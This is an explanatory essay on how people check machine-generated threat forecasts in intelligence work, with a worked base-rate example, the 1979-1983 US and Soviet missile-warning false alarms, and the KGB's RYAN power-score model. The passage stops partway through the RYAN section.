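# Human verification of machine-generated threat forecasts in intelligence analysis

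## How warnings are produced and what it means to check a forecast

Warning intelligence is analysis meant to tell decision-makers of a threat early enough for them to act on it. The threat may be an invasion, a coup or a terrorist attack, and the decision-maker may be a president or a commander in the field. Warning became a distinct job inside US intelligence only after the Second World War, when the memory of Pearl Harbor and the arrival of long-range weapons made another surprise attack seem intolerable. For decades, warning analysts worked mostly from reports that other people had written. Now software also picks out objects in satellite images, ranks incoming reports, estimates the chance of an attack and drafts assessments. A machine-generated forecast is software output indicating that a threat exists or is coming. Officials who use these forecasts usually add that a person checks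 them, but how reassuring that is depends on what the person does.

*AI and Expertise*, by William Martin (a counterintelligence analyst's pen name), treats intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so she relies on an intelligence service to observe for her and to do much of the interpretation. If the service then delegates part of that work to software, she is two steps from the evidence and has to trust someone else's checking.

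The time available for checking a forecast varies widely. An analyst watching an army mobilise may have weeks to look for more evidence, while an officer watching a radar screen may have minutes. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) describes how Cold War usage separated strategic warning, which comes before an attack and ideally while the enemy is still preparing, from tactical warning, which comes once the attack is under way. Later writers have drawn the line differently, some by whether the warning time is measured in months or days.

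### From collection to the decision-maker

The Chinese intervention in the Korean War shows the whole process of producing a warning, including the point where it failed. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002) uses it as the main example. Cynthia Grabo wrote the textbook in the early 1970s, after some twenty-five years of warning work for the US government. In the autumn of 1950, American and allied troops under General Douglas MacArthur were advancing north through Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border.

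Collection went fairly well. Reports described Chinese forces building up in Manchuria. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if US and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. Around 26 October Chinese troops appeared in Korea, and the Americans took prisoners and identified units. In early November Chinese propaganda shifted to full support for North Korea.

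Analysts interpret such reports by comparing them with indicators. An indicator is an observable event or condition that is more likely if a threat is developing than if it is not. Grabo uses the word more narrowly, for a step an adversary might take that analysts write down in advance, and calls evidence that the adversary is taking that step an "indication". For example, if the indicator is "moves armies to the frontier", a report that a particular army has arrived there is an indication. US agencies began compiling indicator lists around 1948, drawing on historical precedent, the adversary's military doctrine and its conduct in recent crises.

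Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found that published accounts of what makes a good indicator largely agree on six properties: it should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is especially important when checking a warning, because an event that occurs as often in quiet months as before wars doesn't help an analyst tell which is coming. Even with a good list, Grabo expected a major crisis to involve only a small fraction of the listed steps, and collectors to see only a fraction of those. She wrote that ticking off items had never produced a warning and never would.

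An analyst has to write a judgment. Grabo advises preparing for it by keeping the raw information with its original source notes and filing each item under the date the event happened, since a report that arrives today may concern something from last month. She also recommends putting everything, including the rumours and oddities, into a single chronology to see which events cluster.

Specialists then correct points of fact in the draft, such as how much traffic a railway can carry, and supervisors and editors question the judgment and its wording. Agencies also coordinate, which means they try to agree on a text or record where they differ. The result is finished intelligence, which is reviewed analysis for decision-makers, as distinct from raw reporting.

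Review catches errors, but Grabo thought that involving more people often diluted a judgment for the sake of unanimity, and that caveats could pile up until nobody could tell what the analyst had meant. In her experience, the people who were right in a crisis were often a minority within every agency, so the customary footnote recording one agency's dissent would leave out their views.

In the Korean case, the interagency committee responsible for judging enemy intentions reached a conclusion on 15 November that Grabo regards as substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention, though it could have been stronger and clearer. When the Chinese offensive came on 26 November, nobody had halted the UN advance or prepared defences. President Truman and MacArthur had both come to their meeting on Wake Island, a month before the committee's conclusion, believing that intervention was unlikely.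 Grabo doubts that anyone can establish who read the committee's judgment or believed it.

That hardly counts as a success, even though the paperwork was right. A CIA account that Proctor cites describes warning as a fragile chain that can fail at any link, and here the last link failed. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, by a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, identifies a persistent weakness at the same link, where no office is responsible for what happens between the warning, which ends the producer's job, and the decision, which begins the policymaker's.

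On paper, the US military currently assigns each of these steps to a specific organization. Under the Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), a directive last amended in 2020, the National Security Agency supplies intercepted signals and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) supplies imagery and mapping. The Defense Intelligence Agency contributes all-source analysis, which combines reporting from different kinds of collection. A council under the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff seeks consensus on whether to issue a warning, and the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate carries warnings to the Chairman and the Secretary of Defense. The directive also calls for minority opinions to be heard, which Grabo would have approved of, though this is in tension with the search for consensus. As a threat develops, the warning may move through numbered watch conditions,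 from 4 (an environment in which a crisis could arise) to 1 (a crisis is imminent).

Checking at every stage leaves the decision-maker less time. Proctor quotes John Bird, a former US national intelligence officer for warning, as saying that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." A warning issued too soon may be a false alarm, where the threat does not exist or does not materialise. Some writers in Proctor's survey think that customers forgive a false alarm more easily than a missed attack. Others reply that repeated false alarms make everyone less responsive.

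### Where software enters

Software now works at several points on the path, and a checker has a different job at each of them.

*Detecting* is the most established use. Maven, a program that began in 2017, finds objects in satellite pictures and other data. NGA now runs its imagery side. According to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80%. If Maven marks a shape as a missile launcher, an analyst can check the image.

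*Ranking* determines what the analyst opens. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. Ranking mistakes are much harder to notice, because an analyst can carefully check the top fifty items in a queue and still not learn that item 5,000 shows a launcher.

*Forecasting* goes beyond what an image shows. Whitworth wanted Maven to find known objects and also anomalies, such as an enemy truck where nobody expected one or a weapons plant that has suddenly become busy. An analyst can confirm the plant's activity, but the claim that it points to an attack is an inference about the future.

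*Drafting* is the newest of these uses. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, had announced plans for AI "coworkers" that would flag trends, help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the written criteria for US analytic products. Ellis said the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them. However, it would help both to write drafts and to review them. If one model did both jobs, it might well be prone to miss the same errors it was prone to make.

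### Four kinds of check

"A human reviewed it" can mean at least four things.

Checking a forecast's input data means confirming that an image shows the labelled place on the labelled date, that the sensor was working, and that the records describe what the model's builders thought they described. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, tells analysts to ask where data came from and why they were produced. Its example is an analyst who predicts how one county will vote from Twitter posts collected in another, which would be the wrong data even if every post were genuine.

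One way to check a forecast is to look for corroboration, which is support from a source that does not depend on the same data. Whitworth told Defense One that in this business "you're always looking for some corroboration", and that an agency needs it before it briefs a commander or the President on a potential threat.

**Does the reasoning hold?** Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in June 1968, ostensibly for a Warsaw Pact exercise. An analyst could have correctly identified every unit, with confirmation from several sources, and still not known whether this was an exercise or the start of an invasion. To check the analyst's answer, a reviewer needs to know which other explanations the analyst considered and rejected, and why. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, finished reports tend to omit the alternative hypotheses and the weighing of sources, so readers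 can judge little more than whether the conclusion sounds plausible. A reviewer has the same problem when a forecasting model produces only a number.

An official with the authority to release a product can approve it without verifying it, that is, without checking the machine's claim against evidence. The official may have read all the evidence behind the product, or may have confirmed only that the classification marking is right and the addressees are cleared.

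By June 2025, NGA was circulating products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. The label distinguished machine analysis of an image from machine release of the result. A person can release an analysis that no person has examined, and a machine can distribute an analyst's work. Whitworth added that a human may still need to double-check the model for some uses, including warning.

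These checks do not substitute for one another. Excellent data can still lead to a bad inference, and a signature adds no evidence. When an agency says that a human was involved, it is useful to ask which of the four checks that person carried out.

### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows exactly how much a forecast, and then a check on it, should change a person's mind. Suppose that insurgents attack on 2% of district-days, where a district-day is one district on one day. A forecasting system flags 80% of the district-days with an attack and 5% of those without one. If it flags a district this morning, what is the chance of an attack there?

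The analyst needs to know how often an attack comes when the system has flagged the day. The 80% figure is easy to mistake for the answer, but it measures how often the system flags a day when an attack is coming. She also needs the base rate, which is how often attacks happen in general, here 2%.

Take 10,000 district-days. Attacks come on 200 of them, and the other 9,800 are quiet. The system flags 160 of the attack days (80% of 200) and 490 of the quiet days (5% of 9,800). That makes 650 flags, of which 160 are right:

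160 / (160 + 490) = 24.6%

About three flags in four are false alarms, because days without an attack are so common that even a small error rate on them produces more flags than the attacks do. A flag is still useful, since it raises the chance of an attack from 2% to nearly 25%. On a day without a flag, the chance is only about 0.4%.

A flag from the same system would mean something quite different where attacks were more or less common. In a district where attacks came on 20% of days, a flag would mean an 80% chance of attack, but where they came on one day in a thousand, the chance would be less than 2%. A vendor who quotes only the system's 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate leaves out the number the analyst needs most, which is the chance of an attack when the system raises a flag.

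The analyst now checks the flag against a second source, perhaps an agent network that knows nothing of the system. This source reports signs of preparation on 60% of attack days and 10% of quiet days.

| | Attack days | Quiet days | Chance of attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All district-days | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| System flags the day | 160 | 490 | 24.6% |
| Flag, and second source reports signs | 96 | 49 | 66.2% |
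| Flag, and second source reports no signs | 64 | 441 | 12.7% |

If the source reports signs, the chance of attack rises to about 66%. If it does not, the chance falls to about 13%. But a third of the corroborated flags are still false, and a district whose flag the source does not support is still about six times as likely as usual to be attacked. Finding nothing is therefore a reason to lower the estimate, but a poor reason to dismiss the flag.

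All of this depends on the second source being independent of the system. On attack days, it must be equally likely to report signs whether or not the system flagged the day, and the same must hold on quiet days. Suppose the second source is a summary someone wrote from the system's own output. It then reports signs on all 650 flagged days, so it can't help distinguish the 160 correct warnings from the 490 false ones. The chance of attack stays at 24.6%, but an analyst who mistook the summary for an independent source would report 66%.

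Partial dependence is harder to notice, because the source is real and separate from the system but tends to be wrong on the same days. Suppose the agents hear the same market rumours that feed the system, and so report signs on 40% of the quiet days that it wrongly flags, instead of 10%. If nothing else changes, the chance of attack when the two agree is now 33%.

Even before machine forecasts, several reports of the same data could look like separate sources. Grabo complained that during crises, situation reports repeating 48-hour-old raw data poured in on analysts who could barely keep up with their reading. Her remedy was to keep original source notes, so that an analyst could trace each report back and check whether it shared a source with the others. The same tracing works when two models have learned from the same records, or when a drafting tool has quoted a forecast without naming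 it.

### Why a forecast is harder to check than a detection

If software reports six launchers in a field, a better image or a person on the ground can confirm whether they are there. Dstl's guidance calls questions like this puzzles, meaning that new information can solve them and somebody can check the answer. Forecasts of what people will do are closer to what the guidance calls mysteries. An analyst may know which activities to look for and still have no known answer to compare with her own.

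Forecasts are hard to check partly because the event hasn't happened yet. Grabo described a warning as a hypothesis that "can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late." The adversary may not even have decided what to do. A 1992 US task force, which Proctor quotes, observed that intelligence cannot easily anticipate decisions that the people concerned have not yet made. Before the event, a checker can examine the evidence for a forecast (whether the troops have moved, whether a second source has seen them, whether an exercise would explain the movement) but cannot check the forecast itself.

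Waiting to see what happens is a less useful check on a forecast than one might hope. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and deployed to the border on 7–8 May. One regiment reportedly drew its ammunition on 9 May and then had to give it back. An analyst who in mid-May had forecast an invasion would have looked foolish by July. Her forecast would have been wrong if she had said "within a month", but if she had given no date, nothing that happened in June or July could have counted against it. A forecast needs a place, a deadline and preferably a probability before anyone can score it.

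A warning may also prevent the event it forecasts. In October 1962 the United States did not attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba, but Grabo argues that this did not make a forecast of an American attack wrong. She says the Soviet Union removed the missiles because it thought an attack was likely, and that it was right to think so. That seems correct, but her argument relies on knowledge of what the two sides believed. The absence of an attack would be equally consistent with there never having been a danger.

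Acting on warnings can make a system's record look worse. In the worked example, suppose that a commander reinforces every flagged district, and that this deters half of the attacks that were coming there. Of the 160 attacks that the system foresaw, 80 now take place, so attacks occur on 12% of flagged days instead of 25%. The log contains 120 attacks in all, of which the system flagged 80, so its apparent detection rate falls from 80% to 67%. If the reinforcements deterred every attack they met, the log would contain 650 flags with no attack and 40 attacks with no flag. The system would look worse than useless, even though its warnings had helped prevent 160 attacks.

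Keeping the log more carefully will not solve this problem, because true warnings and false alarms leave the same entry when someone acts on them, which is a flag followed by reinforcement and a quiet day. An experimenter would leave a random half of the flags unanswered and compare the outcomes. A commander would probably not agree to that, and Dstl's guidance notes that analysts rarely know what would have happened had they acted differently and that the military has few people free for controlled tests. Sometimes evidence of the adversary's plans turns up later. Grabo writes that in Vietnam and Laos, captured documents and prisoners sometimes gave accurate accounts of operations planned for a whole season, even where counteraction had badly disrupted the capacity to carry them out. Analysts can use such evidence to credit a warning of an attack that never came, but they cannot count on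 getting it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People who check automated outputs can trust them too much or too little, and researchers have produced both errors in experiments. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

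In the worked example, an analyst who reports "the system has flagged this district, so the chance of attack is about 25%" is relying on the machine but shows no bias. She would be biased if she reported the flag as a confirmed attack, or if she left her estimate unchanged after the agents reported nothing. Software that writes prose may make this error more likely. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Such assessments can present a wrong hypothesis with the same structure and confidence as a right one.

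Aversion is harder to recognise, because an analyst who dismisses every flag will be right three times out of four. Whether she is wrong to dismiss them depends on what she would do instead. If her own judgment caught half of the attacks, with as many false alarms as the system, she would miss 60 more attacks in every 10,000 district-days by relying on it instead of the system. She might never find this out, because she remembers the false alarms, and if her commander has been reinforcing the flagged districts, some of those false alarms were attacks that the reinforcements prevented.

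## The missile-warning false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Several times between 1979 and 1983, computers in the United States and the Soviet Union reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and the officers on duty had to decide whether to believe them. A missile warning is closer to a detection than to a forecast, because other instruments can look for the missiles. This should make it one of the easiest machine-generated warnings to check, but the people checking it have only minutes.

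### How the United States checked a missile warning

American missile warnings passed through NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, which had its computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed satellite and radar data and sent the results to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland.

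*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, describes its most important safeguard, which engineers call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars detect solid objects in flight, so each can independently corroborate the other. Something that resembles a rocket's heat, such as a patch of glare, should leave no radar track, and a piece of space junk that shows up on radar should give off no exhaust.

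The second sensor takes time to detect an attack, though. Land-based missiles would take about thirty minutes to arrive. Satellites should detect their launch almost at once, but the northern radars would pick them up only several minutes later. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner and destroy the command posts.

While they waited, officers conferred by telephone at up to three levels. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the four command posts compared their information. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the President, but nobody had ever convened one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another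 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms led to threat assessment conferences. The base rate of real attacks among all these warnings was zero.

One of the four false alarms came on 3 October 1979. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the warning call at four in the morning. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that one of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine's missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the Pentagon duty officer to add Brzezinski and the Defense Secretary to the call, but the officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Waiting for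 the predicted impact shows conclusively whether a warning is real, but it is tolerable only when the missile is expected to land in the sea.

In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired several real missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the computers' possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began. The conference lasted five minutes, until officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). More sensors could have confirmed that these were missiles without showing where they were headed.

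### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, and the computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The attack was a simulation from a test. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how convincing it was. In an explanation that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded for the President to read, Defense Secretary Harold Brown conceded that the operators could not immediately identify the indications as spurious.

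The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, bypassing NORAD's computers. Within sixty seconds, officers at both places had noticed that the direct feeds did not match the attack on the screen. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had found none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, which by Brown's account dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly longer timeline, with the test data live for three minutes and NORAD's assessment coming after eight minutes.

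The alarm seemed much worse to Brzezinski, who was at home in bed. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, quotes Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, retelling what Brzezinski had told him. In this account, Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the President would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. If Brown and Gates are both right, staff at the command posts had doubts within a minute, but Brzezinski didn't learn of them until several minutes later, when he was about to wake the President.

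Meanwhile, ten fighters and the President's emergency command plane had taken off, the latter without the President aboard. Accounts conflict over what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also describes a full alert. Brown's account is more official and was written within two weeks of the alarm, but he was trying to reassure the President. NORAD's own report might settle the question, but in 2012 the Archive was still waiting for the Air Force to declassify it.

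According to the Archive, software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display. It calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force's chief of staff that his own staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but was refused for lack of funds.

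Brown assured Carter that a new rule had ruled out a repeat, because nobody could connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records test data passing as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The second time, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position, but no forces moved. The new rule did not prevent the error, but it made the error easy to catch, because everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test and was on a shared voice line.

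### June 1980: a failing chip

The next false alarms, in the early summer of 1980, came from a device that did no analysis. It prepared the filler messages that NORAD continually sent to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the device began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random, so different command posts received warnings of different attacks.

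On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too short a time for anyone to respond. The fault recurred on 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and lasted longer. The senators' report and Brown's memorandum to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) give enough detail to reconstruct what happened fairly closely.

| Time after first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
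|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC: two submarine missiles, soon rising to 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| Under 2 minutes | | SAC sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| Before 6 minutes | SAC: display cleared | Crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 minutes | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 minutes | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | Pentagon duty officer convened a display conference |
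| Shortly afterwards | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all marked as having already landed | Threat assessment conference convened; Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to launch |
| 32 minutes | | Conference ended |
| 33 minutes | | SAC ended its alert |

The officers had good reason to disbelieve the alarm, because the direct feeds from the sensors were empty, the command posts' screens showed different things, and the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes.

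*False Alerts* (1980), a later Department of Defense memorandum from Brown, gives part of the reason the false alarm took half an hour to end. NORAD's staff were best qualified to judge the data, but they could not see what their own system was sending. Their screens got the information by another route and never showed a false missile, and the staff assumed that everyone else was looking at the same thing.

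The conference procedure also caused trouble. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to close the incident and let all parties know there was no threat. But Pacific Command treated a threat assessment conference as a signal to launch its command plane. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. In Washington, the President's command plane had taxied into position for take-off before a senior officer told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

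Technicians then installed a program to catch the error if it came back. On 6 June NORAD reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. The new program failed to stop the false data, SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and SAC crews started their engines again. This time a display conference began within two minutes, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the data, and the alert was over in seventeen minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the President's plane did not move.

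### What the inquiries found

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. They believed that people had correctly recognized an electronic failure. They also defended SAC's decision to start the engines, since bombers caught on the ground would be lost and crews could shut the engines off again. That defense seems right, within limits. Because SAC could take a small, reversible step on weak evidence, nobody had to risk the bombers by deciding instantly whether the warning was real.

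They were more critical of how the Air Force ran the system. Three commands shared management of the warning equipment, a fourth developed it, and its computers were bought under the same rules as payroll computers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, disagreed about the buying rules. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) found no evidence linking them to the false alarms or to delays in upgrading the computers. It blamed the delays on divided management and on orders to use standard military computers that did not meet NORAD's needs. GAO also considered the danger more serious, writing that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

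Most of the repairs made it easier for people to compare one source of information with another:

- NORAD gained a display of its outgoing messages, with an alarm that sounded if one reported an attack.
- The filler message got a new format with no space for missile numbers.
- A permanent voice line let the command posts warn each other about a false display.
- NORAD built a separate site for tests, as it had wanted to do before 1979.

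Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy code, a stronger check on the messages. The sending computer calculates a short number from the whole message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. The older checks could miss a burst of errors, and some parts of the system had been removing and reattaching them in transit. Brown admitted in August that without the new code, the same fault would probably put false missiles on the screens again.

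SAC also changed its rules. In mid-June Brown had told Carter that the bombers' alert status must rise on any warning, however unlikely. By 21 July, SAC had a new instruction not to raise its posture until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence or data arrived directly from the sensors (Budura, 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*). The Air Force had accepted that checking a warning would leave the bombers less time to escape.

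In 1985 GAO told Congress that fixing the 46-cent chip and the testing arrangements had cost more than $16 million. In another review that year, GAO still could not confirm that the false events had stopped.

After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought that Washington would have worried about a similar alarm on the Soviet side, and complained of "complacency" about false alerts (State Department, 1979). When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, an unnamed defence official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

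### September 1983: Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The best-known test of the Soviet safeguards came three years later, but it left no comparable documentary record. Most of the story comes from interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, and from his superior, General Yuri Votintsev, who made the incident public in the 1990s.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new network of satellites watching the American missile fields. A siren sounded, and the computer reported a launch and gave the report the highest reliability rating. It then reported four more launches. Relations with Washington were very poor. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior Soviet officials feared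 a Western first strike that year.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was valid; he could not launch anything himself. Missiles would arrive in about half an hour, so the longer he took, the less time his superiors would have to respond. By his account, operators watching the satellite's visible-light picture saw no missile trail, but the launch sites lay near the line between day and night, where a trail would have been hard to see. Within about five minutes he reported a false alarm, a judgment he later described as a 50-50 guess at best. It was confirmed when ground radars found nothing and no missiles arrived. The best-known accounts mention no movement of Soviet forces. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's detectors had registered as rocket exhaust.

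Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he thought had gone into service before it was ready, and he had no confirmation from radar.

The lack of radar confirmation was still weak evidence against an attack when Petrov picked up the telephone. Ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, which would have taken many minutes for missiles launched from the American interior. The radars would probably have been blank at that point whether or not an attack was under way. The Americans had much stronger evidence in 1979 and 1980, because their satellites should already have detected any launches and showed none.

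Petrov's other reasons for doubting the warning were better but hardly conclusive. He reasoned that an all-out first strike would involve far more than five missiles, but Soviet planners also worried about a smaller strike aimed at their leadership, and more missiles could have followed the five the satellite had reported. The same reasoning would have failed badly in Colorado in 1979, when the false warning showed an enormous attack because someone had written it to look like a real one. He also distrusted the system because it was new, which was sensible but would have been just as good a reason to ignore a true warning.

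### How much did human judgment contribute?

Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. In the American cases, this slightly overstates the officers' role and understates the importance of the equipment. The officers succeeded mainly because SAC and the Pentagon had a second connection to the sensors. Without it, they would have seen a convincing attack on their screens in November 1979 and had only NORAD's word that the June 1980 warning was false. Officers still had to notice the mismatch and decide which screen to believe. Petrov had much less to compare, so his decision depended far more on judgment and also on luck.

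Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. When he received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single system's data could have led to a nuclear launch, because the leadership would have required confirmation from radars, satellites and intelligence. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, considered the alarm the closest the world had come to an accidental nuclear war. The required procedure doesn't establish what frightened leaders would have done with fifteen minutes left and an officer's assurance that the attack was real. Petrov probably spared them that decision, which was a considerable achievement even if they would have decided correctly.

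People also disagree about the danger in the American cases. GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, points out that the officers had favourable conditions and might have been more nervous if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. An overlap with a test was plausible, since the launches near the Kurils came less than three months before the chip failed. Sagan also objects that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape lets officials avoid asking why the system was built so that one small fault could put an attack on the screen.

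The officers' record is also limited because every one of these alarms was false. An officer who dismissed all warnings without looking would have done as well as Petrov and better than SAC. The cases show that people could recognise a false attack, at least when they had other sensors to consult, but not whether the same people would have recognised a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" at the command posts on 3 June even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. They asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of a false one, but did not claim to know.

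## The KGB's computer model of a Western nuclear attack

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union looked for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. It wanted warning days or weeks earlier than satellites and radars could give by detecting missiles in flight, which would leave only minutes to respond. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, called the effort Operation RYAN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". (It is also commonly called VRYAN, which adds the word "surprise".) A computer model compared Soviet and American power, while intelligence officers abroad watched for preparations such as evacuations and blood drives.

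*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the source of most of what is publicly known about the model. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. An appeals panel released part of the review in October 2015. Many of the blacked-out passages seem to identify sources, so readers often can't tell who supplied a claim.

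### A score for Soviet power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it later in the decade. According to the Board, it contained 40,000 weighted items of data. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures. The State Planning Committee supplied classified data on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The individual items and their weights remain unknown, but the KGB reportedly based them on the military, political and economic factors that it thought had decided the Second World War.

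The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, is said to have received monthly reports.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---:|---|
| 70 | Safe from an American first strike, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe |
| 45 | The score that the model gave by 1984 |
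| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The released text also contains the claim that the Soviet Union would then attack first, within a few weeks. The words introducing this claim are blacked out, so a reader can't judge how its source would have known. The threshold may well be right, but the claim of an automatic attack looks doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the Board's own findings that the model apparently had no link to military plans and that there was no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans based on it.

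The score measured relative strength, so even a perfectly accurate one would not have forecast war. KGB analysts could treat it as a warning only because they assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. That assumption was questionable, since the United States had held a much larger nuclear lead in the 1950s and had not attacked. The choice of data was also questionable, because factors that decide a long industrial war, such as the size of the labour force, may matter little in a nuclear exchange. The published thresholds had no probability or date attached, so nobody could check them against events.

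The model's pessimistic results had some basis. American simulations built to approximate the model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. But the simulations showed only that the Soviet Union was vulnerable, not that anyone intended to attack it. The Board also suspected that a numerical answer appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

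### Collecting signs of an attack

Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB and became Soviet leader in late 1982, launched the collection effort at a KGB conference in May 1981. He told the officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. A special institute had until November to write the reporting requirements, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers abroad thought the rushed deadlines had produced poor requirements.

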